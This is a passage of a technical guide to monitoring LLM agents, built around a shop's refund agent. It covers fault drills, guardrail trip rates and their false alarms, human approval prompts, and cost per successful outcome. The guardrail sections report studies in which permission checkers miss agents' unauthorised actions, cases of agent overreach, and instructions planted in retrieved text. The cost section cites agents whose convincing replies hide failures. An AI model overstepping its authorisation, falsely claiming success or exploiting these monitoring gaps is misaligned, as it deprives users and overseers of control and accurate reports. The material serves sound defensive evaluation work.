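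| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 63% |
| Timeout | 92% | 60% |
| Missing tool | 91% | 40% |
| Renamed argument | 91% | 59% |
| Plausible wrong value | 59% | 60% |

The agents noticed nearly every fault that came with an error message, but an ordinary error counter would catch those too. They missed 41% of the wrong values, which an error counter would also miss because the trace marks those calls as successful. If the order lookup returns $36 for the $60 kettle, the agent may well refund $36, and no step will be logged as an error.

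The 60% in the bottom row is less reassuring than it seems, because Kraishan compared only the final state of the simulated systems. If an agent reads a wrong delivery date and repeats it to the customer, the database doesn't change, so this comparison would not detect the error. A model judged whether agents had noticed a fault, and its agreement with a person was moderate (kappa 0.69). It could judge only what agents wrote, so it counted agents that noticed a fault but didn't mention it as having missed it.

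Two obvious remedies did little to help. Kraishan told one pair of models to check every tool result, and they caught no more faults than without the instruction. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored 9.3 points lower than their ordinary counterparts at noticing faults. They changed course more often but recovered no better. Most of these models date from 2025, so a team should repeat the test with its own models.

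*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found the same weakness with 12 kinds of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the worst passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used wrong tool output. The paper's program records a run and replays it with a fault added, so a developer can test a fix against the same failure.

The better defence is to check values as they enter the run. The refund tool can compare the requested amount with the price in the payment record, and the order tool can reject a delivery date that precedes the order. The span should record each failed check and the name of the rule.

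Telemetry can also miss a fault completely. One of the faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) is a tool that never responds. Tracing libraries normally send a span only when it ends, so a call that hangs forever leaves no span. Every tool call needs a time limit, even if only so that the failure appears in the trace.

These experiments measure how agents respond to faults, but no benchmark can measure how often a particular shop's tools return wrong values in production. The shop can roughly estimate that rate from failed value checks. If one order lookup in 200 returned a wrong price and the agent missed 41% of those errors, about two of the 1,000 daily runs would go wrong, compared with about 20 if one lookup in 20 did.

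### A fault drill for the refund agent

The shop can run similar tests on a copy of its system with simulated payments:

| Planted fault | What the telemetry should show |
|---|---|
| The payment succeeds but the reply is lost | two attempts, one key, one payment |
| The payment goes through ten minutes after the timeout | "unknown" at first, then "paid" once |
| The order lookup returns the wrong price | a failed value check on a successful call |
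| The policy search never answers | a span that ends in a timeout |
| The refund tool renames a field | an error, then a corrected call or a handover |

The team should inject each fault many times and do an equal number of fault-free runs for comparison. If results vary as much as Kraishan's, it would need about 70 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even the large effect of a missing tool. The refund agent's task is simpler, so its results should vary less. The team should also give a few of the faulty traces to an engineer who doesn't know which fault is in which. If the engineer can't identify the fault, the trace needs another field.

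## Guardrail trips and blocked calls: error rates and live traffic

A guardrail can stop a bad tool call before it runs. If the refund agent requests $600 for the $60 kettle, a check on the amount can refuse the request before any money moves. That is a guardrail trip, and because the refund tool never ran, it is also a blocked call. Trips are easy to count, but the count doesn't show how many were correct, and it doesn't include bad requests that got past the guardrail.

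### Where guardrails act

A guardrail can act at five points in a run:

| Point | What it could look for in the refund agent | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | instructions aimed at the agent | the whole run |
| Retrieved text | instructions hidden in an old support ticket | the agent following them |
| Tool request | a refund larger than the price paid | the payment |
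| Tool result | another customer's address | the agent using or repeating it |
| Reply | a promise of money that nobody sent | the customer reading it |

Guardrails also reach their decisions in different ways:

- A fixed rule compares known values, such as the refund and the price.
- A permission limits what the agent can do in any run. The refund agent's login might let it read orders but not delete them.
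- A trained classifier gives a text a score, and software compares the score with a threshold.
- A model-based check has a language model decide from context, for example whether the customer agreed to store credit. It is slower, and the same request can get different verdicts.
- Human approval pauses the run until somebody agrees.

Products combine several kinds of guardrails. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode where a model, instead of the user, approves the coding agent's actions. The model doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go through a fast yes-or-no check, and any that it flags go to a slower check that reasons before deciding. A separate classifier scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning instead of blocking. Warnings and blocks need separate counts because only a block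 prevents the agent from doing something.

Guardrail trips should be totaled separately for each point where the guardrail runs, because error rates can differ between points. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on agents that act in physical surroundings. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, wrongly flagged 18.4% of harmless tasks when it checked the agent's plan and 2.7% when it checked what the agent perceived.

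### Why the number of trips is ambiguous

Suppose the refund agent's guardrails usually trip six times a day, and one week that number changes. Several causes are possible:

| Cause | Trips | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| More people attempt fraud | rise | reviewers confirm more of the trips |
| Someone sets a stricter threshold | rise | scores look the same as before |
| The shop starts selling to businesses, which return goods in bulk | rise | wrong trips cluster among the new customers |
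| A new prompt makes the agent request wrong amounts | rise | trips begin with one agent version |
| The guardrail stops receiving requests | fall | the number of checks falls, but the number of runs doesn't |

The last cause is the most dangerous, because the chart seems to show that nothing is wrong. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text-only classifiers on a channel they could not read. The classifiers blocked none of 100 harmful inputs and none of 200 harmless ones. If customers send the shop photographs of broken kettles, a text-only check should record "not evaluated" for each one, because "passed" would hide the fact that the photograph was never checked.

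A broken guardrail can also trip more often. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the requests Claude Code sent to the model that approves its actions, then sent them to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. It refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict, so it wrongly blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23. Missed bad actions fell from 10 to 1 of 24, which would have looked like better judgement to anyone who didn't know about the refusals.

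Trips alone don't prove that a guardrail works, though vendors sometimes treat them as proof. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a blocked action, and calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work". Those blocks could equally be false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, if each session had about 26 checked calls, 10% of sessions would contain a wrong block (1 − 0.996^26), even if no agent at Gusto attempted anything dangerous.

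Trip rates also depend on the denominator. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent. The agent took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it may act freely. A reviewing model checked the other 720 and denied seven, which is 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. The second figure would fall if the agent did more work inside the sandbox.

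### Why most trips can be wrong

Even an accurate guardrail produces mostly false alarms when harmful runs are rare. Take a million runs, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a guardrail that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

| | Trips | Passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless runs | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

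Only 950 of the 5,945 trips, or 16%, are right. In general, if *h* is the share of runs that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful runs the guardrail catches and *f* the share of harmless runs it flags, then

share of trips that are right = *ch* / (*ch* + *f*(1 − *h*))

Catching every harmful run would raise the share of correct trips only to 17%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 28%. The share also depends on the traffic, and if an attack increases the harmful runs to 10,000, it rises to 66% with the same guardrail. A team that checked its trips during an attack would therefore greatly overestimate the share for an ordinary week.

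Whether 16% is acceptable depends on what happens when the guardrail trips. At the same rates, the refund agent would have about six trips a day if it handled 1,000 runs, and five of them would be wrong. A clerk can review six cases in a morning. But if each trip automatically sends the customer a refusal, the shop would turn away about five honest customers a day to stop one bad refund.

### A record for each trip

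To investigate a trip, a reviewer needs to know more than that it happened. Here is a record for a business customer who returned ten kettles:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Guardrail and version | `refund-risk`, version 14 |
| Point of action | tool request, `issue_refund` |
| Rule | unusually large refund |
| Score and threshold | 0.83, threshold 0.80 |
| Decision | blocked |
| What the agent did next | handed the case to staff |
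| Final outcome | staff refunded $600 the next day |
| Later review | wrong trip: the customer had bought ten kettles |

The final outcome and the review of the guardrail's decision need separate fields, because staff may pay a refund that the guardrail was right to stop. This can happen when, for example, every refund of that size needs a second look.

The shop should also keep the scores of requests that passed, so that it can calculate how many more trips a threshold of 0.75 would have caused last month without testing it on customers. If the guardrail relies on the internal activity of the agent's model, the shop should also record that model's version. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines how the false-positive rate of such a guardrail can shift after a model update, even when the guardrail and its threshold stay the same.

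OpenTelemetry doesn't yet have a standard way to record guardrail activity. Microsoft ships a library with a guardrail span, `apply_guardrail`, which is nested under the model call or tool call it protects. If several guardrails check the same call, each gets its own span. But OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page still listed no guardrail operation in late November 2026. The conventions' separate repository may hold a newer draft, though it had no official release when Wang checked in August.

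*OTEP*, a May 2026 proposal by the GitHub user eeee2345, suggested another format, with fields for the rule, the version of the rule set, the severity and the action, which could be "allow", "block", "warn" or "ask". A maintainer redirected the discussion to the separate repository, and eeee2345 closed the proposal the same day. Another user, slovingu8688-beep, pointed out that no standard event existed for an action that a system evaluated and deliberately didn't carry out. The shop could borrow Microsoft's span name and the four actions from *OTEP*, but it would still have to add its own fields for the score, the agent's next step and the later review.

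### Error rates on tests and live traffic

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its constitutional classifiers, which stop conversations that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the first version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later set-ups:

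| System | Live traffic refused | Compute, relative to the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production version | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The paper compares the production version's 0.05% refusal rate with the original's 0.38%, which overstates the improvement because the previous-generation system in the table refused only 0.073%. Two of the other designs refused less than the production version. The big gain is in compute, where the production version would add less than 1%, assuming the older system still added about 24%. It achieves this with a probe, a tiny classifier that reuses the main model's existing calculations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and more than 99% of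 those cases go through. A monitor that counted each of them as a trip would report about 110 times as many trips as refusals.

The 0.05% is a share of all traffic and includes any correct refusals, so the share of wrong refusals can't be higher than that. The classifiers also cover a narrow subject, and general-purpose guardrails wrongly stop far more. On harmless real-world content, versions of the guardrail in *PGuard* (2026) stopped 3.7% to 5.1% of users' text messages and 2.3% to 2.8% of text replies, but at most 0.6% of messages that mixed text with other media. At the rates for users' text messages, the refund agent would wrongly stop 37 to 51 customers a day. On two test sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the rates for users' messages were mostly higher, from 6% to 15%. Such test sets are good for comparing guardrails, but they overstate how often a guardrail will wrongly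 stop ordinary customers.

You can learn very little about live rates from a small test. The university-policy assistant in *Carolina Guide* (2026) wrongly refused one of 15 harmless questions. That result is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 32%. For the refund agent, that range would mean between two and 320 wrongly refused customers a day.

For tool requests, Anthropic tested Claude Code's two-stage check on 10,000 of its own employees' calls, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside:

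| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removed most of the false alarms but also let through some of the dangerous calls. With 52 cases, the true miss rate for real overreach could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

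Yang and colleagues got much worse results on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The three products' checkers missed between 54% and 93% of the actions the user had not authorised, and blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised ones. Codex's checker blocked 7% of the unauthorised actions and 10% of the authorised ones, so a block from it did not indicate that an action was unauthorised. The tasks were deliberately hard, and many requests did not say whose files the agent could delete. Most live calls are more routine, which probably explains much of the gap between these results and Anthropic's 0.4%.

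### How people answer approval prompts

Human approval is also a guardrail, and people approve nearly every request. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to the August 2026 announcement. Most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

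Planted requests are a better test. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database, and Anthropic had a product to promote. But neither easily explains why the refusal rate fell by more than two-thirds within a session.

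The prompt's contents also affect the answer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. In one example, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file containing raw invoices that the user said not to share.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
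|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact tool arguments added | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| User's instructions and full history added | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Volunteers approved clearly fewer unsafe requests when they had extra information. The benefit of rearranging that information is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 points, with an interval that includes zero. Real reviewers may also do worse than these volunteers, because bad requests rarely make up half of what they review.

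Many live prompts resemble the top row. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found products that show only "Allow this action?", so the user has to guess what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of those reports, the user had let the agent proceed without prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the effect clear (some reports involved both).

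For the refund agent, a manager might have to approve every refund above $200. The approval prompt should show the price paid, the delivery date, any earlier refund on the order and the policy rule. If each approval takes 17 seconds longer, as in the table, 50 approvals a day add about 14 minutes. The shop should record how long each decision takes and occasionally include a planted request with a simulated payment, because it can't tell from the approval rate alone whether the requests are good or the manager is tired.

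Because users often approve requests out of habit, their past approvals are also poor labels for testing other guardrails. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewing model on requests that OpenAI's users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The test counts the other 0.9% as unnecessary friction, but some of those blocks may have been correct.

### Estimating what got through

Reading a random sample of the runs that passed can reveal misses, but when harm is rare, the sample must be impractically large. In the earlier example, 50 of the 994,055 passes are harmful, so a shop would need to read nearly 60,000 passes for a 95% chance of finding one. At three minutes each, that would take about 3,000 hours. If the shop reads 1,000 and finds no harmful runs, there could still be as many as about 3,000 misses.

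A random sample is still useful for finding common mistakes, such as a guardrail that misses wrong amounts in one reply out of 50. To find rarer ones, reviewers should read more of the runs that scored just below the threshold and weight them by their chance of selection. Payment records and complaints turn up mistakes that the guardrail scored as perfectly safe. If a model reviews the runs, the shop also has to correct for that model's errors.

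Planted test cases give a miss rate directly because the right answer is known, but they have to resemble real trouble. Claude Code's full check missed 5.7% of the synthetic leaks but 17% of the real overreach. The result also depends heavily on the kind of case. OpenAI's reviewing model denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections and 90.3% of synthetic overreach. A team that improves its guardrail after each test needs some cases it has never used. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test the improved auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Over all the attacks, misses fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns that the 7% is not a miss rate for real traffic.

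A new guardrail can also run in record-only mode, where it logs its decisions on live traffic but doesn't enforce them. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production version this way for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026. The main advantage is that the run continues, so the team can see what happens next. When a guardrail blocks a refund, the shop can't be sure what would have happened otherwise, but in record-only mode the payment and any later complaint show whether a block would have been right. This mode also reveals a guardrail's mistakes before they affect customers. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared two classifiers that choose an agent's permissions for each task. One removed a permission the agent needed in 21% of tasks and the other in 11%. Record-only mode would log these mistakes without causing the tasks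 to fail, as enforcement would.

The shop should keep its old guardrail running during the trial, because the new one doesn't block anything. It can then focus its review on requests that only one of them flags. A request that only the new guardrail flags is either a false alarm or a problem the old one has been missing. The shop should also review a sample of the requests that neither flags, since both guardrails can miss the same problem.

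### What to learn from blocked calls

A blocked call can mean that the agent tried something it shouldn't, that its permissions are too narrow, or that the task was unclear. Yang and colleagues found strong evidence that unclear tasks are a cause. Agents attempted an unauthorised action on at most 3% of requests that named the exact target, but on between 31% and 75% of requests that gave only a range of tickets. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in their experiment, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned.

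They then added one sentence to each request saying which part of the system, which owner's objects and which component the agent could change, and had the checkers judge those 132 actions and the authorised ones again:

| Product | Unauthorised actions missed, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
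| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas changing a threshold usually lowers one and raises the other. The added sentences contained the same rules used to decide which actions counted as unauthorised, so this is close to the best possible result. The agents also improved with the added sentences, attempting no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs.

If the refund agent's blocked calls come mostly from customers with two open orders, the shop should first check whether its prompt says which order the agent may refund. If the blocks began with a new prompt or model, the agent is more likely the cause. To rule out a change in the guardrail, the team can run last month's stored requests through the current guardrail. It should repeat the test several times because verdicts vary. Claude Code's checker, tested three times on the same 24 actions, missed 13, 10 and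 16 of them.

The agent's response to a block matters as much as the block. OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide says that after a denial the agent must find a materially safer path or ask the user. In OpenAI's illustration of seven denied actions, the agent continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped for the user in three. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The refund agent's trace should show whether the agent stopped, asked the user, repeated the call or tried something else. A reviewer should start with the cases where it tried something else and check whether the new action would have had the same effect as the blocked one. Repeated calls also belong in the count of duplicate calls.

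If staff nearly always overrule a block, the agent's permission may be too narrow. If managers approve 98 of 100 blocked refunds to business customers, the shop could raise the limit for that group, but it should first check those refunds against the orders and the policy. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so the managers may have approved the refunds without reviewing them.

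## Cost per successful outcome: formulas, benchmarks and bills

Every guardrail check, approval and judge call adds to the cost of processing a refund, and the shop pays for failed runs too. Cost per successful outcome is all of this spending divided by the number of successful outcomes.

### What one run costs

Model providers usually charge different prices for fresh input, cached input and output. Reasoning tokens, which a model uses to work through a problem before answering, normally count as output even if nobody sees them.

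The four model calls in the earlier example read 15,000 tokens. With perfect caching, 4,500 of these are fresh and 10,500 are cached. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 fresh, $1 cached and $50 as output. With invented figures for everything else, a run costs about 40 cents:

| Part of the cost | Amount | Cents |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 4,500 tokens | 4.5 |
| Cached input | 10,500 tokens | 1.1 |
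| Output | 2,000 tokens, of which 1,400 are reasoning | 10.0 |
| Tool fees | one refund | 5.0 |
| Guardrail model | one check | 3.0 |
| Automated judge | one grade | 8.0 |
| Retried calls | average over all runs | 1.0 |
| Human review | 5% of runs, three minutes each at $30 an hour | 7.5 |

The agent's own tokens make up less than 40% of the total, so a dashboard that only multiplies tokens by prices would miss most of the cost. The table also leaves out the cost of repairing mistakes, which depends on how often the agent fails.

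Cutting tokens doesn't necessarily cut the bill by much. If the shop removed 1,000 tokens from the first prompt, the four calls would read 27% fewer input tokens, but the run would cost only 3% less. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) tested shorter agent instructions on 40 tasks and found no change in cost. It priced fresh, cached and output tokens separately, whereas most earlier work reported savings as if every token cost the same.

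Bai and colleagues found that input tokens drive the cost of agentic coding. A team should therefore check which part of its own bill is largest before trying to reduce it.

### Counting each token once

OpenTelemetry recommends recording four token counts: input, output, tokens read from a cache and tokens written to one. The input count already includes cached tokens, so

uncached input = input − tokens read from the cache

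If the provider charges a separate price for cache writes, the shop also has to subtract those tokens and price them at that rate. Pricing all 15,000 input tokens as fresh and then adding the 10,500 cached ones again gives an input cost of 16 cents instead of 5.6.

The structure of the trace can also cause double counting, because the same fields can appear on each model call and on the `invoke_agent` span above it. Adding up every span would then give 30,000 input tokens for the refund run. If a subagent did the work, its tokens might appear three times: on its model calls, its own agent span and the parent's.

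The simplest rule is to add up only the model calls, including those made by guardrails and tools, and use the agent's total as a check. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's list had no separate field for reasoning tokens, so a team that wants to know how much of its output is reasoning has to add one.

Missing records are harder to correct. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents that control robots, estimates that Kimi K3 cost $624 over 84 tasks. It completed two, so the estimated cost per success was $312. But only 57 of the runs had valid token records, and the estimate assumes that the other 27 cost the same on average. If long runs lost their records more often, the true cost was higher. The shop can catch missing records by comparing its token totals with the provider's invoice every month.

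### Why the formula divides by the success rate

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of getting one correct answer by retrying. Let *C* be the average cost of an attempt and *R* the chance that it succeeds. You pay *C* for the first attempt, and with probability 1 − *R* you are back where you started. The expected cost *v* is therefore

*v* = *C* + (1 − *R*)*v*, which gives *v* = *C*/*R*

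An agent that costs $0.40 a run and succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts on average, so a success costs $0.50.

This derivation assumes that attempts are independent, so a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, but an agent that misreads an ambiguous policy will probably misread it again. The derivation also assumes a reliable test of success, which is needed to know when to stop retrying. Finally, it treats a failed attempt as harmless, which is wrong if the agent has already paid the wrong customer.

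If a task can never be solved, *R* is zero and the expected cost is infinite. An average over many tasks can hide this. Suppose the agent always gets 800 of 1,000 requests right and can never solve the other 200. Its success rate is 80%, so the formula still gives $0.50. But if the shop's program makes up to five attempts at each request, it spends $320 on the solvable requests and $400 on the others, or $0.90 per success. Allowing a sixth attempt would raise the cost per success further.

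Erol and colleagues avoid the infinite cost by calculating each problem's cost separately and capping it at what a human expert would charge. The refund agent needs a similar cap. The shop can rerun a sample of failed requests on a copy of the system to see how often a second attempt works. If it almost never does, staff should take over after the first failure.

The need for a reliable test is easy to overlook because benchmarks supply the answer key. Erol and colleagues had a small, cheap model guess at random on multiple-choice science questions. Its cost per correct answer was about $0.0002, against $8.07 for the best real model, because random guessing eventually gets every question right, while the real model's cost included the expert's fee for questions it never solved. Without the answer key, though, nobody could tell which guesses were correct.

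### When the cheaper agent costs more

Suppose the shop is choosing between agent A, which costs $0.40 a run and succeeds 80% of the time, and agent B, which costs $0.15 and succeeds 45% of the time. A success costs $0.50 with A and $0.33 with B, so B looks better.

Now suppose staff finish each failed task for $6. If *H* is that cost, then

cost per task = *C* + (1 − *R*)*H*

Agent A costs $0.40 + 0.20 × $6 = $1.60 per task, and agent B costs $0.15 + 0.55 × $6 = $3.45. The ranking reverses because B leaves far more work for staff. Agent A is cheaper whenever a repair costs more than about $0.71, which is less than two minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour.

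Staff can only repair the failures they know about. If *u* is the share of failures that nobody notices and *L* is the average loss from each, then

cost per task = *C* + (1 − *R*)[(1 − *u*)*H* + *uL*]

Suppose half of agent A's failures go unnoticed because its replies are convincing, while only 10% of agent B's failures go unnoticed because it usually says when it has failed. Each unnoticed failure costs the shop $50 in wrong payments, complaints and lost customers.

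| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per successful outcome | $0.50 | $0.33 |
| Cost per task if staff repair every failure | $1.60 | $3.45 |
| Cost per task with unnoticed failures | $6.00 | $5.87 |
| Cost per task in the shop's accounts | $1.00 | $3.12 |

The ranking reverses again, and agent A now costs as much as having staff handle every request. The bottom row leaves out the unnoticed losses, so the shop would believe that A saves it $5 per task. The assumption about A is plausible, given how many of Advani's failed retail runs ended with a false claim. The shop can estimate *u* from the random sample of runs its staff already review. *L* is much harder to estimate, so it makes sense to try several values.

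### Benchmarks that report cost and accuracy

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued early on that agent evaluations should control for cost. Recent results show why. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), published in October, gave agents 555 tasks in simulated business systems. The last column divides its estimated cost by the number of tasks passed:

| Model | Tasks passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
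| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 464 | $16.12 | $0.035 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 459 | $191.00 | $0.416 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 451 | $106.95 | $0.237 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 448 | $4.77 | $0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 439 | $5.86 | $0.013 |

Luna has the lowest cost per pass, but Gemini would be the better choice for a shop that pays staff $6 to repair each failed task. Gemini passed 16 more tasks than Luna for an extra $11.35, or about $0.71 per additional success. Opus passed 11 more than Luna for an extra $186, or about $17 each, so having staff finish those tasks would be cheaper. But gaps of 11 or 16 tasks could easily be due to chance. The costs also exclude caching discounts and the expense of running the simulator and the judge.

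*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of work but mostly older models. It reports 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. In most of its comparisons, more reasoning effort lowered accuracy, so spending more on reasoning can make results worse.

Princeton University's *HAL* site lists agents with the same accuracy but very different costs. On a simulated airline customer service benchmark, two agents scored 56.0%, one for $42.11 and the other for $11.36. On a scientific programming benchmark, two scored 9.2%, one for $111.11 and the other for $1.74. These results are good evidence that price is a poor guide to quality, but they won't help a team choose a model in December 2026 because Princeton has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

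The site also shows how grading errors can inflate the cost per success. On a test of reproducing scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after people corrected grading errors. The bill was $87.16 either way, so the correction lowers the cost per success by about 19% without any change to the agent.

Many leaderboards still make this calculation difficult. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the cost of HAL's 242 agent evaluations at about $46,000, or $190 each on average. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, lacked the detail needed to produce the same estimate for its 101 agents. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* reports quality and cost for whole agent systems, since the same model can perform very differently with other tools or planning methods.

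Costs from real use can be much higher than benchmark costs. Arena (2026) ranks agents on tasks its users bring. In August, Claude Opus 5 on its high setting cost $1.78 per task there, about five times its average in CRM-Agent-Bench. The tasks and perhaps the settings differ, so this doesn't show that benchmarks underestimate costs in general. Arena scores agents by "net improvement", which combines signals such as tool reliability and task completion, so dividing the cost by that score wouldn't give a cost per success.

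### Bills and budget overruns in 2026

Most published bills for 2026 are for coding agents. Uber used up its annual budget for two of them in four months, according to SemiAnalysis, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month ($18,000 a year) unless someone approved more.

A company that had set no usage limits reportedly ran up an even larger bill of $500 million in a single month. Fortune (2026) names the company as Amazon, but SmarterX, citing Axios, does not name it. Overruns also seem common at other companies. Fortune reports that a third of companies say their AI initiatives go over budget "mostly or always".

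IDC (2026) cites data showing that average token prices fell by about half in a year without lowering bills, because agents used more tokens. If usage doubles when prices halve, the bill stays the same, so cost per success falls only if the extra tokens produce more successes.

None of these accounts reports how many tasks the agents completed correctly, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the cost per success. The closest is SmarterX's report that Uber's chief operating officer found the spending harder to justify because higher usage wasn't producing proportionally more useful features.

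George Sivulka, chief executive of the AI company Hebbia, makes a similar argument in Fortune (2026). He thinks the problem was inefficient use, not the number of tokens. Meta's experience supports him, because token use there was a misleading measure of productivity. When an internal dashboard ranked employees by token use, some had agents do research for hours just to climb the ranking, and staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

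A spending limit is still worth having because it stops a loop from running all weekend. It should apply to each run as well as each month, because one runaway refund task can cost far too much without noticeably changing the monthly total. The customer doesn't always cause a sudden rise, since a caching fault at the provider can also use up a customer's limits.

### What sellers mean by "resolved"

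Some sellers of support agents charge only for successful cases. The buyer then doesn't pay for tokens the agent wastes on loops or failed attempts, but the bill depends on how the seller defines success.

Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for its agent Fin, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. HubSpot has charged $0.50 per resolved conversation since April 14, 2026. Zendesk tells customers to ask its sales team for prices, but The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* puts them at about $2 per resolution, or $1.50 for buyers who commit to a volume. Sierra negotiates the criteria for a billable outcome with each client.

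| Seller | What counts as success | What happens when staff take over |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | the customer confirms the answer or asks for no more help | the buyer pays if its own procedure planned the handover, and usually not otherwise |
| Zendesk | 72 hours without a follow-up, then a language model approves the conversation | no charge |
| HubSpot | the conversation ends without a handover, typically after a period of silence | no charge |
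| Sierra | criteria that the seller and client agree in advance | usually no charge |

Silence is weak evidence of success because, as The Pricing Conundrum points out, a satisfied shopper and one who has given up both stop writing. Sher confirms that Intercom bills for a customer who leaves frustrated with Fin's answer, although a handover triggered by detected frustration is free. When Fin works with another company's helpdesk, 24 hours of silence after its last answer is enough for Intercom to bill, according to Fin's pricing page. A customer who was wrongly refused may take much longer to complain.

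Zendesk's language-model check is stricter than treating a customer's silence as a resolution, but the model checks only the conversation. If the agent promises a refund and never sends it, the conversation can still look resolved. Intercom credits the buyer if the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period. Its rule doesn't mention a customer who starts a new conversation about the same kettle, so the buyer might pay for both conversations.

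Even Intercom has described its rules wrongly, saying at a company event that a conversation wouldn't count as a resolution if the buyer's staff replied after Fin. It corrected this in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a complaint thread started by bosbeest, an Intercom customer. The buyer pays if its own customer got an answer and didn't ask for more help, whatever staff do afterwards.

Vendors can also widen the definition of what they bill for. Intercom moved from charging for "resolutions" to charging for "outcomes", which include planned handovers to staff. The buyer may have wanted such a handover, but at the shop's rates the case costs $6.99 if a clerk then has to do all the work.

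In May 2026, Zendesk changed its headline figure, the automated resolution rate. The rate now includes two tiers: "verified" resolutions, which passed a language model's check, and "contained" resolutions, which include conversations that failed that check, according to Zendesk's description of the tiers. Buyers pay only for verified resolutions.

Suppose 1,000 conversations include 450 verified resolutions and 150 contained ones. Counting both raises the rate from 45% to 60%, although the agent hasn't changed. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) warned customers about the increase and said that it would recalculate up to two years of history. The dashboard should therefore stay consistent, but a rate copied into a report in April can't be compared with one from June.

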